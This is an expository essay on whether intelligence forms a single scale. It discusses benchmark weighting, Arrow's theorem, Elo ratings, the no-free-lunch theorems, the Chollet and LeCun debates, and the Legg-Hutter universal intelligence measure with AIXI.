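The fact that humans did not evolve better memories shows at most that evolution could not produce them without significant drawbacks under ancestral conditions. Computers also have limited energy and memory, but the birth canal does not limit their size as it does the size of a human baby's head.

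### Switching between specialists

A mind can sometimes avoid a compromise by keeping several specialised systems and using whichever suits the situation. Del Giudice and Crespi describe two ways mammals respond to predators. A fast but inaccurate circuit through the amygdala triggers immediate fear, and a slower one through the cortex examines the threat more carefully.

A computer program could store a thousand specialised programs and run only the one it needs, so it would do each task as well as the best specialist it contained. Kelly says a do-everything mind cannot match specialised agents, but this one would consist of them. It would not outperform any specialist at that specialist's own task, but it could dominate another mind without doing so.

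A program that switches between specialists needs storage for all of them and a reliable way to choose between them. Del Giudice and Crespi warn that systems with several answers to the same problem can end up in conflict. Some tasks also need several abilities at once. Explaining a proof to a ten-year-old takes both mathematics and a sense of what children find confusing, and a program that could use only one at a time would do it badly.

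A pocket calculator uses far less energy to do arithmetic than a language model does, but language models can already use other programs as tools, including calculators. Whether the calculator then counts as part of the model's mind depends on where we draw the boundary. People gain the same advantage when they use calculators.

### Training AI models for one skill

Developers often train a finished language model further to improve one skill, which lets them see what happens to its other skills. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics did not transfer their gains to other areas.

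The researchers then trained versions of one model on mathematics alone. Those that learned by imitating worked solutions often lost general abilities, while those that learned by reinforcement, which means attempting problems and getting rewards for correct answers, did well in other areas too. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better than imitation, even when both methods taught the new task equally well. How much a model forgot depended on how far training had moved its answers on the new task from the original model's.

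If how much a model forgets when it learns a new skill depends so much on the training method, much of that forgetting must be avoidable. These models were probably still well short of their frontier, where even the best method would have to weaken one ability to improve another.

The benchmark evidence for trade-offs between skills is also weak, since the negative correlations in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* come mostly from arithmetic. Epoch AI's contrast between Claude and OpenAI models could reflect a trade-off in company resources. A company that spends its money and researchers' time on programming has less left for mathematics, even if a single model could excel at both.

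## Can many abilities be combined into one score without arbitrary choices?

If a mind can gain one ability by losing some of another, giving minds a single score requires deciding how much each ability counts. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that no way of deciding is privileged. They take intelligence to be the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Scoring this capacity requires listing the kinds of task, weighting them, measuring performance on each and combining the results, perhaps with a rule that incompetence at an important task drags down the whole score. Each step can be done in several sensible ways. A system might get 3.56 on one composite, but there will always be another composite, about as plausible, that gives a very different result.

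We could narrow the choice by counting only tasks that matter to humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that this favours us. Most of our plans would fail in the deep sea, and it would be just as fair to count the tasks that matter to dolphins, which would give us a low score for echolocation.

### Three systems, three tasks

Suppose three systems take three tests, each scored from 1 to 3:

| System | Mathematics | Writing | Navigation |
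|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Each system's scores total 6, so equal weights give a three-way tie. If mathematics gets 34% of the weight and the other two abilities get 33% each, X comes first with 2.01, followed by Z with 2.00 and Y with 1.99. Y comes first if writing gets the extra weight instead, and Z does if navigation gets it.

Even with equal weights, the totals depend on how someone divides up the tasks. If an examiner splits mathematics into algebra and geometry, and each system scores the same on both, X's total becomes 9, Z's 8 and Y's 7.

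Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, tried to find weights that do not depend on such decisions. Their method, Nash averaging, treats evaluation as a game in which one player picks systems to get high scores and the other picks tasks to keep the scores low. The second player's best mixture of tasks supplies the weights. Adding copies of a task does not change the result, because the copies share one task's weight. In our example, the tie remains even after the examiner splits mathematics. On a set of Atari video games, the method ranked humans level with the best programs of the time.

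But the weights depend on which systems are included. If a fourth system with scores of 5, 1 and 1 is added, the weights become 27%, 33% and 40%, and X falls behind Y and Z although none of their scores has changed. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that Nash averaging may use only a few of the tasks and provides no way to give important tasks more weight.

The example is extreme because the three systems are perfectly balanced. When abilities correlate strongly, most sensible weightings produce similar rankings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly allow for this by saying that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that correlations are weak. They rely on Howard Gardner for evidence that the correlations are weak in humans, but his separate intelligences turned out to correlate. Their argument is much stronger for comparisons between different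 kinds of mind, because we can infer little about machines from correlations found among people.

### Savants and strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider calls AIs with jagged abilities, including today's chatbots, "savant systems". Chilson and Schwitzgebel report her warning that people who expect AI to behave just like a normal human before it becomes superintelligent might be caught off guard.

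Even if intelligence could be measured on a single scale, a machine would not have to pass through a human-like stage as it improved. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare increasing intelligence to climbing a mountain, where every hiker who reaches the summit passes the three-quarter mark, but hikers can take different paths. A machine could likewise reach the human level overall with a very different mix of strengths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also deny that this mountain has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

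They call AI "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of minds that think as we do. Familiarity comes in degrees, and a dog's mind is more familiar to us than an octopus's. Their main example is image-recognition software, which will mislabel a picture that someone has altered in certain ways no human would notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that such programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people cannot see, though critics take the errors as proof that the software understands nothing. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that we lack general intelligence.

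Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a system can make a bizarre mistake and still be intelligent, or score high on an IQ test without being broadly capable. This is reasonable when judging overall ability, but one reliable failure is still enough to disprove a claim of dominance.

### Letting the tasks vote

We could try to avoid weights by ranking one system above another if it does better on most tasks. In the example, Y beats X at writing and navigation, Z beats Y at mathematics and navigation, and X beats Z at mathematics and writing. This rule therefore ranks Y above X, Z above Y and X above Z, which is a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in elections in 1785.

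In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply his theorem to AI by treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. If a benchmark uses only each task's ranking of the models, it cannot always produce a consistent overall ranking and also meet all four of these conditions:

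- It works for every possible pattern of rankings.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the benchmark.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two, so adding a third model cannot change it.
- No single task decides every comparison.

Many benchmarks break the third condition because they rank each model by how often it beats the others. In an example from Zhang and Hardt with nine tasks, two models tie for first place until a new model is added. One leader beats the new model on all nine tasks and the other beats it on only six, so the first leader moves ahead, even though the order of the two leaders on each task hasn't changed.

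Arrow's theorem assumes that we ignore the margin by which one model beats another on each task. If we average the scores instead, adding a new model cannot change the order of the old ones. But averaging treats a point on one task as worth the same as a point on another. In our example, marking mathematics out of 30 instead of 3 would put X first, just as giving mathematics a larger weight would.

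Zhang and Hardt measured how much this matters by replacing some of a benchmark's correct answers with random ones, which should shrink the gaps between models on each task without changing their order. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tasks rank models very differently, this reversed up to 54% of all pairs of models in the overall ranking, compared with 11% on GLUE, whose tasks give more similar rankings. They chose the replacements to disrupt the overall ranking, and allowed almost all of a task's answers to become random. When at least half of each task's answers had to stay unchanged, the figure for the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%.

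The theorem also needs the first condition. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this condition is unreasonable for benchmarks because real measures do not rank models in every possible pattern. Our example produces a cycle because each system comes last at something. If one of the three never came last, majority voting would rank them consistently.

Gordienko and colleagues found real cycles. On questions about formal logic, they compared models by accuracy, speed and the shortness of their answers. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of the three measures. But over many combinations of models, measures and subjects, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. When all three measures were of accuracy, the ranking was always consistent, as expected, because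 they measure nearly the same thing. With one measure of accuracy plus speed and length, it was consistent 80.84% of the time. These cycles come from weighing accuracy against speed and length, so they are weak evidence that different mental abilities would produce cycles as often.

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, treats environments as voters on which of two agents is more intelligent. He shows that one environment should not decide alone, because another agent could earn the same reward there by repeating the first agent's actions while ignoring everything it observes. With infinitely many environments, Arrow's result no longer rules out a fair vote. Consistent voting rules exist in which no single environment determines the outcome, but nobody can write one down, because every proof that they exist is non-constructive. Different rules would rank some agents differently,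 so we would have to choose a rule instead of choosing weights.

### Ratings from games

In a competitive game, nobody needs to list or weight tasks, because players can simply play each other. Arpad Elo's rating system for chess turns the results into one number per player. It predicts that

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Under the Elo rating system, a player 200 points ahead should win 76% of the time, and one 400 points ahead 91%. After each game, both ratings change according to how surprising the result was. In a common version, beating an equal opponent earns 16 points, while beating an opponent rated 400 points lower earns about 3. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that a popular website uses Elo ratings to rank language models, although the ratings contain no information about tasks. The site's users still affect how much each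 kind of task counts through the questions they choose to ask.

Elo ratings assume that skill is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Rock, paper and scissors would all get the same rating, which predicts even odds even though rock always beats scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a similar cycle among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the second version beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

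Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) show in *On the Limitations of Elo* that ratings can mislead even without a cycle. Suppose player 1 beats player 2 and player 3 each 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. If each pair plays 100 games, player 1 wins 110 and player 2 wins 140. Elo therefore rates player 2 higher, although player 1 beats both opponents more often than not. The players have a clear order, but Elo's formula also requires their win rates to match the gaps between their ratings, and no set of ratings fits these results.

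Cycles may matter less among strong players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, studied nine games, creating about 1,000 programs for most of them, including some that tried to lose. They sorted the programs by strength and looked at how many different styles each level contained. Cycles were most common at the middle levels and rarer among the strongest and weakest programs, giving the shape of a spinning top. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar shape in more than 10,000 human games of Chinese chess.

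Weak strategies can form very long cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Each strategy's early moves identify it to the opponent, and the two then follow a prearranged table of which one should lose. A player trying to win would not play this way. Perfect players of noughts and crosses, by contrast, always draw with each other, so they cannot form a cycle.

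The pattern in games like Go doesn't show that minds in general become easier to rank as they get smarter, because everyone in a game of Go has the same aim, while minds can be good at different things. The pattern also fails in some games, such as Blotto, where players divide a fixed army between battlefields and strong play needs more and more variety. Blotto is closer than Go to the situation of a mind dividing limited resources between abilities.

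### When every weighting agrees

Suppose system V scores 5 for mathematics, 2 for writing and 2 for navigation. Its lead over X, which scores 3, 2 and 1, is

2 × (weight of mathematics) + 0 × (weight of writing) + 1 × (weight of navigation)

This is positive whenever the weights are positive. Changing the units of a test cannot reverse the result either, because V still does at least as well as X on every test. V therefore dominates X, and we can call V smarter on these three tasks without choosing weights. But V does not dominate Y, which writes better, so "smarter" can be true of some pairs and undefined for others.

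The computer scientist Ed Felten gave this answer to Kevin Kelly on the Princeton CITP blog in 2017. He wrote that playing centre field in baseball takes many skills, such as running, throwing and hitting, but every major-league centre fielder is far better than he is at all of them. A reader replied that we know which skills make a good centre fielder but understand less well what makes up intelligence. The reply has some merit, because ranking one mind above another only when it is better at every task avoids choosing weights but still requires choosing the tasks. Adding a task can leave two ranked minds unranked, but it can't reverse their order.

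Weights can also be less arbitrary than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest when we know what a system is for. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) treats weights as something users request when comparing models. A hospital and a shipping company can reasonably choose different weights.

Even when neither system dominates the other, most weightings may rank them in the same order. A system that scores 30, 20 and 1 scores lower than Z at navigation, but it ranks higher overall under any weighting that gives navigation less than 90% of the total. This comparison requires comparable units across tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure.

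By the earlier estimate, one of two randomly chosen people would strictly dominate the other, scoring higher on all eleven tests, about 17% of the time. Language models' scores correlate more strongly. Under the same assumptions, and with the average correlation that Ilić and Gignac found, one of two randomly chosen models would beat the other on all 12 of their tests about 35% of the time. Dominance would be more common between models released years apart.

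Between species, strict dominance probably never holds if the list includes everything that animals do. Bats interpret sonar better than we do, and some fish sense electric fields. Strict dominance also does not hold between humans and today's AI systems, whose abilities are uneven. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect that we will keep some advantages as long as our minds and AI systems have different designs. But a different design does not guarantee us an advantage. Pocket calculators, for example, work differently from our minds and are better than us at arithmetic.

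Felten expects machines to overtake us gradually, in one dimension after another. If a machine counts as smarter than humans only when it at least matches us at every task, it may not qualify until long after it has passed us at nearly all of them.

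## Do no-free-lunch theorems rule out general intelligence?

In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved that if we weight every possible problem equally, every learner gets the same score, including one that guesses at random. Researchers call such results no-free-lunch theorems, because a learner that does well on some problems has to do badly on others. Critics have used these theorems to argue that general intelligence cannot exist.

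### Every learner ties

Suppose that three mushrooms are each either edible (E) or poisonous (P). A learner finds out about the first two and has to guess the third. There are eight possibilities:

| First two mushrooms | Third is edible | Third is poisonous |
|---|---|---|
| E, E | EEE | EEP |
| E, P | EPE | EPP |
| P, E | PEE | PEP |
| P, P | PPE | PPP |

The learner cannot distinguish between the two possibilities in each row, so it makes the same guess for both and is right for exactly one. Whatever rule it follows, it is therefore right in exactly four of the eight cases. A learner that guesses by tossing a coin also averages four.

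Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a far more general version. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* lists its assumptions. Each item has one correct label, with no noise, and the score is the share of unseen items the learner labels incorrectly. The average gives every possible labelling the same weight. With ten possible labels instead of two, every learner gets 90% of the unseen items wrong on average, by a formula that Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*.

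One of Wolpert's examples is cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods. A researcher hides part of the data, tests each method on the hidden part and keeps the method with the fewest errors. In "anti-cross-validation", the researcher keeps the method with the most errors. The two procedures work equally well when their results are averaged over all possible labellings of the data.

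*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved a similar theorem about searching for the best of a finite number of options, such as the highest place on a map. A search method picks a place, checks its height, and uses the heights found so far to pick the next place. If every assignment of heights to places is equally likely, all methods do equally well on average after visiting the same number of places. Someone who always heads downhill will, on average, find the summit as quickly as someone who always heads uphill. The theorem counts only visits to new places and ignores computing time.

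Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint later worked out exactly when all search methods tie. For a tie, any two functions that have the same values in different places must be equally likely, as Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) explain in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*. On our map, Switzerland would have to be no more likely than a country with the same heights shuffled at random, where the top of the Matterhorn could be right next to the bottom of a valley.

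The theorems also imply that no learner dominates another over the full list of possible problems, because a learner that did would have a higher average. A person therefore does not dominate a coin on that list. We should be suspicious of arguments that use the theorems to show that machines cannot be smarter than people, because the same reasoning would show that people are not smarter than coins.

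### Simple patterns break the tie

Now suppose that mushrooms growing together are often of the same kind, so that EEE and PPP each have a probability of 20% and the other six possibilities have 10% each. One learner guesses that the third mushroom will match the first two whenever those agree, and guesses "edible" otherwise. It is right 60% of the time, with 20% coming from the top row of the table, 10% from each of the two middle rows and 20% from the bottom row. A learner that guesses a mismatch whenever the first two agree is right 40% of the time, and a coin flip is still right 50%.

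If EEP and PPE were the likely possibilities, the learner that expects a mismatch would be right 60% of the time. More generally, *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that every distribution of problems on which a learner does well has an "inverse" on which it does badly. In Wolpert and Macready's geometric version, a method's performance depends on how closely it is aligned with the problems it faces. They accept that in practice nobody faces every possible problem with equal probability. But they warn that the existence of some structure in the problems does not justify any particular method, because the method has to suit that structure.

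The no-free-lunch theorems are a mathematical version of a philosophical problem David Hume raised in 1739, when he pointed out that past experience gives us no reason to draw conclusions about anything we have not yet experienced. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, adds that cross-validation beats its opposite, choosing the model that does worst in validation, only under an assumption that nobody has formalised.

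The gap is real, but it affects specialized programs as much as general ones. Even a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins depends on new proteins behaving like the ones it was trained on. Protein prediction works despite this, and if the theorems were a reason to give up on general intelligence, they would be an equally good reason to give up on protein prediction.

### From the theorems to minds

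François Chollet wrote in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that there is no such thing as "general" intelligence, and that we know this "for a fact" from the no-free-lunch theorem. He argued that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in the problem of being an octopus. He doubted that a human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body.

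Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the no-free-lunch theorem trivial and thought that citing it in a discussion of AI's limits was "not a promising sign". Yudkowsky himself argues that humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot. In his view, learning from experience works on the Moon because it has enough in common with Earth. Humans would be helpless in a universe where the past was no guide to the future, but we don't live in that universe.

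Getting people to the Moon took a whole civilisation. Chollet stresses that intelligence depends on its surroundings, and that children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence. This is a fair objection to crediting the Moon landing to individual brains alone, but it has nothing to do with the theorem.

Erik Hoel makes a more careful argument in his essay on The Intrinsic Perspective. He accepts that the theorems cover all possible problems regardless of how likely each one is, so instead of relying on them directly, he proposes a broader "No Free Lunch principle", that getting better at one thing generally means getting worse at others. As an analogy, he imagines a superorganism that is fitter in every environment than the fittest organism now living there. It would have to withstand more heat than bacteria from deep-sea vents, multiply faster than ordinary bacteria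 and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He says we can define such a creature but nobody could build it. He thinks the same of a mind that plays perfect Go, factors enormous numbers, tells funny stories and plans world domination.

A machine smarter than humans only has to beat humans, who are slow at factoring numbers and far from perfect at Go, whereas the superorganism has to beat every specialist at its speciality. Like Kelly's version, the principle is a claim about trade-offs, and it has the same weakness because a mind with more resources can sometimes improve at everything. One of Hoel's readers adds that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, despite the no-free-lunch theorems.

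Hoel also wrote in 2017 that specialised programs were replacing generalists. He has since added a note conceding that single AI systems now do very well at many tasks. He expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

### LeCun and Hassabis

The argument resumed in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, then leaving his job as an AI researcher at Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said humans are under the illusion that their own intelligence is general. He gave the example of chess, saying "we suck" at it because we cannot remember enough possible lines of play.

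Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general", because in principle they can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compared them to Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program. He was also impressed that people, who evolved to hunt and gather, had invented chess, and this mattered more to him than how imperfectly they play it.

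LeCun and three colleagues responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt that the comparison with Turing machines is accurate, and say it would miss the point even if it were. They argue that humans, with finite memory and time, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and feel general because they cannot see their blind spots.

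They are right about the fraction. Suppose that each item is described by 40 yes-or-no answers. There are then about 1.1 trillion possible items, and 2^(1.1 trillion) ways to label them all as edible or poisonous. A memory of 100 billion bits has 2^(100 billion) possible states, so it could represent at most one in every 2^(1 trillion) of these labellings. But this way of measuring generality counts every labelling equally, as Wolpert's theorem does, and almost all of the labellings the memory cannot represent are long lists of random answers, so a mind loses little by being unable to learn them.

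Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. With unlimited time and memory, a home computer from the 1980s could also run any program, but we can't infer from that how quickly it would learn a new skill, or whether anyone could teach it one.

Goldfeder and colleagues also use the theorems to argue that generality is not feasible. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This holds if learning one task never helps with another, but they acknowledge that it can when tasks share an underlying structure. Their practical evidence for specialisation is better. AlphaFold, for instance, greatly improved protein structure prediction because its designers built it for that one job, and Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system that also folded laundry would match it.

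They recommend that AI researchers pursue a surprisingly ambitious goal, which they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with this ability could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how fast a system learns. Anyone worried about machines smarter than humans would also worry about such a system, whether or not it was called general.

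### Simple problems and random ones

To say precisely what is wrong with counting all problems equally, we need a measure of how much structure a problem has. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object on a given reference machine (a chosen computer or programming language). A very short program can print a million 1s, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses would almost certainly have to contain the whole list, so it would be about a million bits long.

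Very few strings or labellings can be compressed much. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n − 9) programs that are at least 10 bits shorter, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 512 can be compressed by even 10 bits. Wolpert's theorem gives every labelling the same weight, so nearly all the weight goes to labellings with almost no pattern to learn.

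Lattimore and Hutter point out that weighting all problems equally is strange, because even if the sky has been blue for a thousand years, equal weights make green just as likely as blue tomorrow. They give simpler problems more weight instead, and prove that when there are enough items, some learner does better than chance. They rightly call this result "extremely weak", since the learner in their proof only has to notice when every label it has seen is the same, much like the learner that expected the third mushroom to match.

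Their second, more impressive result concerns a learner that finds the simplest labelling consistent with the examples it has been given and uses it to label everything else. Suppose that the correct labelling of 10 million items takes 10,000 bits to describe, that the items are easy to list, and that the learner is given a random tenth of the labels. It gets at most about 2% of the rest wrong, according to their approximate formula. The examples have to be well spread, though. If 16 items are in order, with the first eight labelled 0 and the last eight labelled 1, a learner given only the first eight will probably label the rest 0 and get them all wrong. No program can carry out this method exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but ordinary compression software can approximate it.

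Simplicity helps much less with search. Everitt and colleagues proved that when simpler functions are more likely, some search methods beat others on average, but only by a limited amount. The limit comes from functions that are zero everywhere except at one point. Such a function is simple to describe, since about 20 bits are enough to pick out one point in a million. Yet if all million points are equally likely, every method needs about 500,000 tries on average to find the right one. Because these functions are simple, they are likely enough that the average search time must grow in proportion to the number of points, whatever the method.

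The researchers warn against reading too much into this, because the constant in that proportion may be tiny (they mention 2^−100), so some methods could still be far better than others in practice. But the needle example shows that a simple problem can still be hard. A genius trying random combinations on a lock can't expect to open it any sooner than anyone else, unless she finds the code written down somewhere.

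### From a fixed rule to Solomonoff induction

Even without a free lunch over all problems, some learners cope with far more kinds of pattern than others. Yudkowsky illustrates this in his reply to Chollet with four ways to predict a sequence of heads and tails:

1. A fixed rule always gives heads a 73% chance.
2. Laplace's rule of succession adds one to the number of heads so far and divides by the number of flips plus two.
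3. A human can also notice patterns in the order of the flips.
4. Solomonoff induction weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity, so it can learn any pattern that a short program could generate, although no program can carry it out exactly.

If a coin lands heads 7% of the time, and 7 of the first 100 flips are heads, Laplace's rule gives the next flip an 8% chance of heads. The fixed rule still gives 73%. If the flips instead repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule ends up giving heads a one-in-three chance on every flip, while a human soon predicts each flip almost perfectly.

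Laplace's rule loses little accuracy by being general. For a fair coin, no rule beats always predicting a 50% chance of heads, but after 1,000 flips Laplace's rule will usually give a probability between 47% and 53%. If the chance of heads is 73%, though, a rule that always predicts 73% does better at the start, because Laplace's rule begins at 50%. Laplace's rule therefore doesn't dominate that fixed rule, even though it is far more useful when we don't know the coin's bias in advance.

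Yudkowsky calls this an informal ordering, and it does not rank all minds on a single scale. If one predictor noticed only patterns that repeat every three flips, and another only patterns that repeat every five, neither would be more general than the other.

He also uses Laplace's rule to answer the octopus example. A brain's control of its own body might resemble the fixed rule, which can never learn, or Laplace's rule when it has already been given 72 imaginary heads and 26 imaginary tails. Laplace's rule would then also start at 73%, but its estimate could change. After 1,000 real flips with 70 heads, it would fall to 13%, and more flips would bring it closer to 7%. A brain can be specialised at birth and still learn something different, though more slowly.

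### How much real problems have in common

This depends on whether the problems we actually face are simple in similar ways. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested this by using trained neural networks to compress the labels in a variety of real datasets. For most datasets, the compressed labels and the network together took up far less space than the original labels, which would almost never happen with random labels.

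They then took data unrelated to images, such as records of airline delays, turned each row of the table into a picture, and gave the pictures to networks designed for images. The networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones, and the researchers could prove that much of what the networks learned would carry over to new cases. Language models also preferred simple sequences of numbers, even before any training.

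The datasets may exaggerate how orderly the world is, since people rarely collect and publish data in which they expect to find no pattern. And an image network that does better than chance on airline delays isn't necessarily as good as a program designed for the job. But the researchers also point to a trend that is harder to explain away, from building separate kinds of systems for images, speech and text to using a single design, the transformer, for all of them.

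The no-free-lunch theorems do show that a learner's performance is always relative to some distribution of problems. Hassabis and LeCun both accept this, but they disagree about how much the problems that matter to us have in common. No theorem about all possible problems can settle that. If these problems have a lot in common, as in the "deep" world Epoch AI describes, one learner that is good at finding the shared structure could do well at nearly all of them. If they have little in common, developers will have to train for each problem separately. The spread of the transformer suggests that they have enough in common for one way of learning to work very widely, though specialists could still outperform a single trained system.

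## Can intelligence be measured across all possible environments?

All learners score the same when every possible problem counts equally, but some score higher than others when simpler problems count for more. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used this weighting to define intelligence for anything that acts, whether a human, a dog or a computer program. They condensed experts' informal definitions into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed each part mathematically. They wanted an absolute measure because an IQ only compares someone with a group of other people, and for machines the comparison group would keep changing as technology advanced.

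### The formula, term by term

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. Guessing none is right a quarter of the time, as is guessing two. An intelligent player would also notice if the coins were biased, and change its guess.

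An agent's success in an environment is the total reward it can expect, but which of two agents does better can depend on when we stop counting. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 on every turn, while another explores for 80 turns at 0.2 a turn and then earns 1 on every turn. After 100 turns the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off, or a rate at which future rewards lose value, by allowing only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.

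Legg and Hutter also require that a computer could simulate each environment. That still leaves infinitely many environments, which cannot all have the same positive weight, because the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give each environment a weight of 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on the reference machine. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight.

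Their justification is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the first four numbers just as well and gives 58 as the fifth, but no examiner would accept that answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Examiners' preference for simple answers doesn't prove that simple environments matter more.

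The full measure is

intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × expected total reward

Legg and Hutter's measure gives each agent a single number, so it can rank any two agents. They argue that an agent acting at random would score low. So would IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, because it excels at chess, a fairly complex environment, but is useless in much simpler ones. They argue that a basic learner that records which actions have paid off after each observation would score higher than both, and higher still if it remembered two steps back or planned two steps ahead. They don't know where humans would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, so they wonder whether people would score very high compared with some learning programs.

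### A ceiling by construction

No agent can score more than 1. If a program is written by tossing a coin for each bit, any particular 10-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming up, which is also its weight. On the kind of reference machine that Legg and Hutter use, no program is the beginning of a longer one, so a single sequence of tosses cannot produce two different programs. The chances of all the programs therefore add up to at most 1, and so do the weights. Since no environment gives a total reward above 1, the weighted sum cannot exceed 1. It cannot reach 1 either, because some environments give no reward regardless of what the agent does.

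Hutter had already described an agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. It combines Solomonoff induction with planning. AIXI uses the weights as its initial probabilities of being in each environment and updates them after every observation. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The Legg–Hutter measure is an agent's expected reward under those same initial probabilities, so AIXI gets the top score by definition. Legg and Hutter say they derived the measure from earlier work on AIXI. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that it is intelligent.

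No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. But Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that programs can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. They use a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less. For example, a program could store a list of what AIXI would do for the first million steps and act arbitrarily after that, when little reward is left. Such a list exists, although nobody knows how to write it. AIXI's score is therefore the maximum among all agents, but among computer programs it is normally a supremum that none of them reaches.

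### Changing the reference machine

Suppose agents A and B differ only in how well they do in a maze and a card game. On one reference machine, the shortest program for the maze is one bit long and the shortest for the card game is two bits, so their weights are 0.5 and 0.25. On another machine, the lengths are swapped.

| Agent | Reward in the maze | Reward in the card game | Score on the first machine | Score on the second machine |
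|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.525 |

A is more intelligent on the first machine and B on the second, although neither agent has changed.

Kolmogorov complexity is less sensitive to the choice of machine. A translator lets one machine run programs written for another, so switching machines changes the complexity of anything by at most the length of a translator. If that is 100 bits, a complexity of a million bits changes by no more than 0.01%. But because the weights are powers of 2, adding 100 bits to an environment's program divides the environment's weight by 2^100, or about 10^30, which could make even the most heavily weighted environment negligible.

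Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if both machines were simple. Leike and Hutter worked out how severe the effect can be when the choice of machine is unrestricted.

In one example, the reward depends only on the agent's first action. AIXI's first action leads to "hell", where the reward is always 0, and any other action leads to "heaven", where it is always 1. On a machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards.

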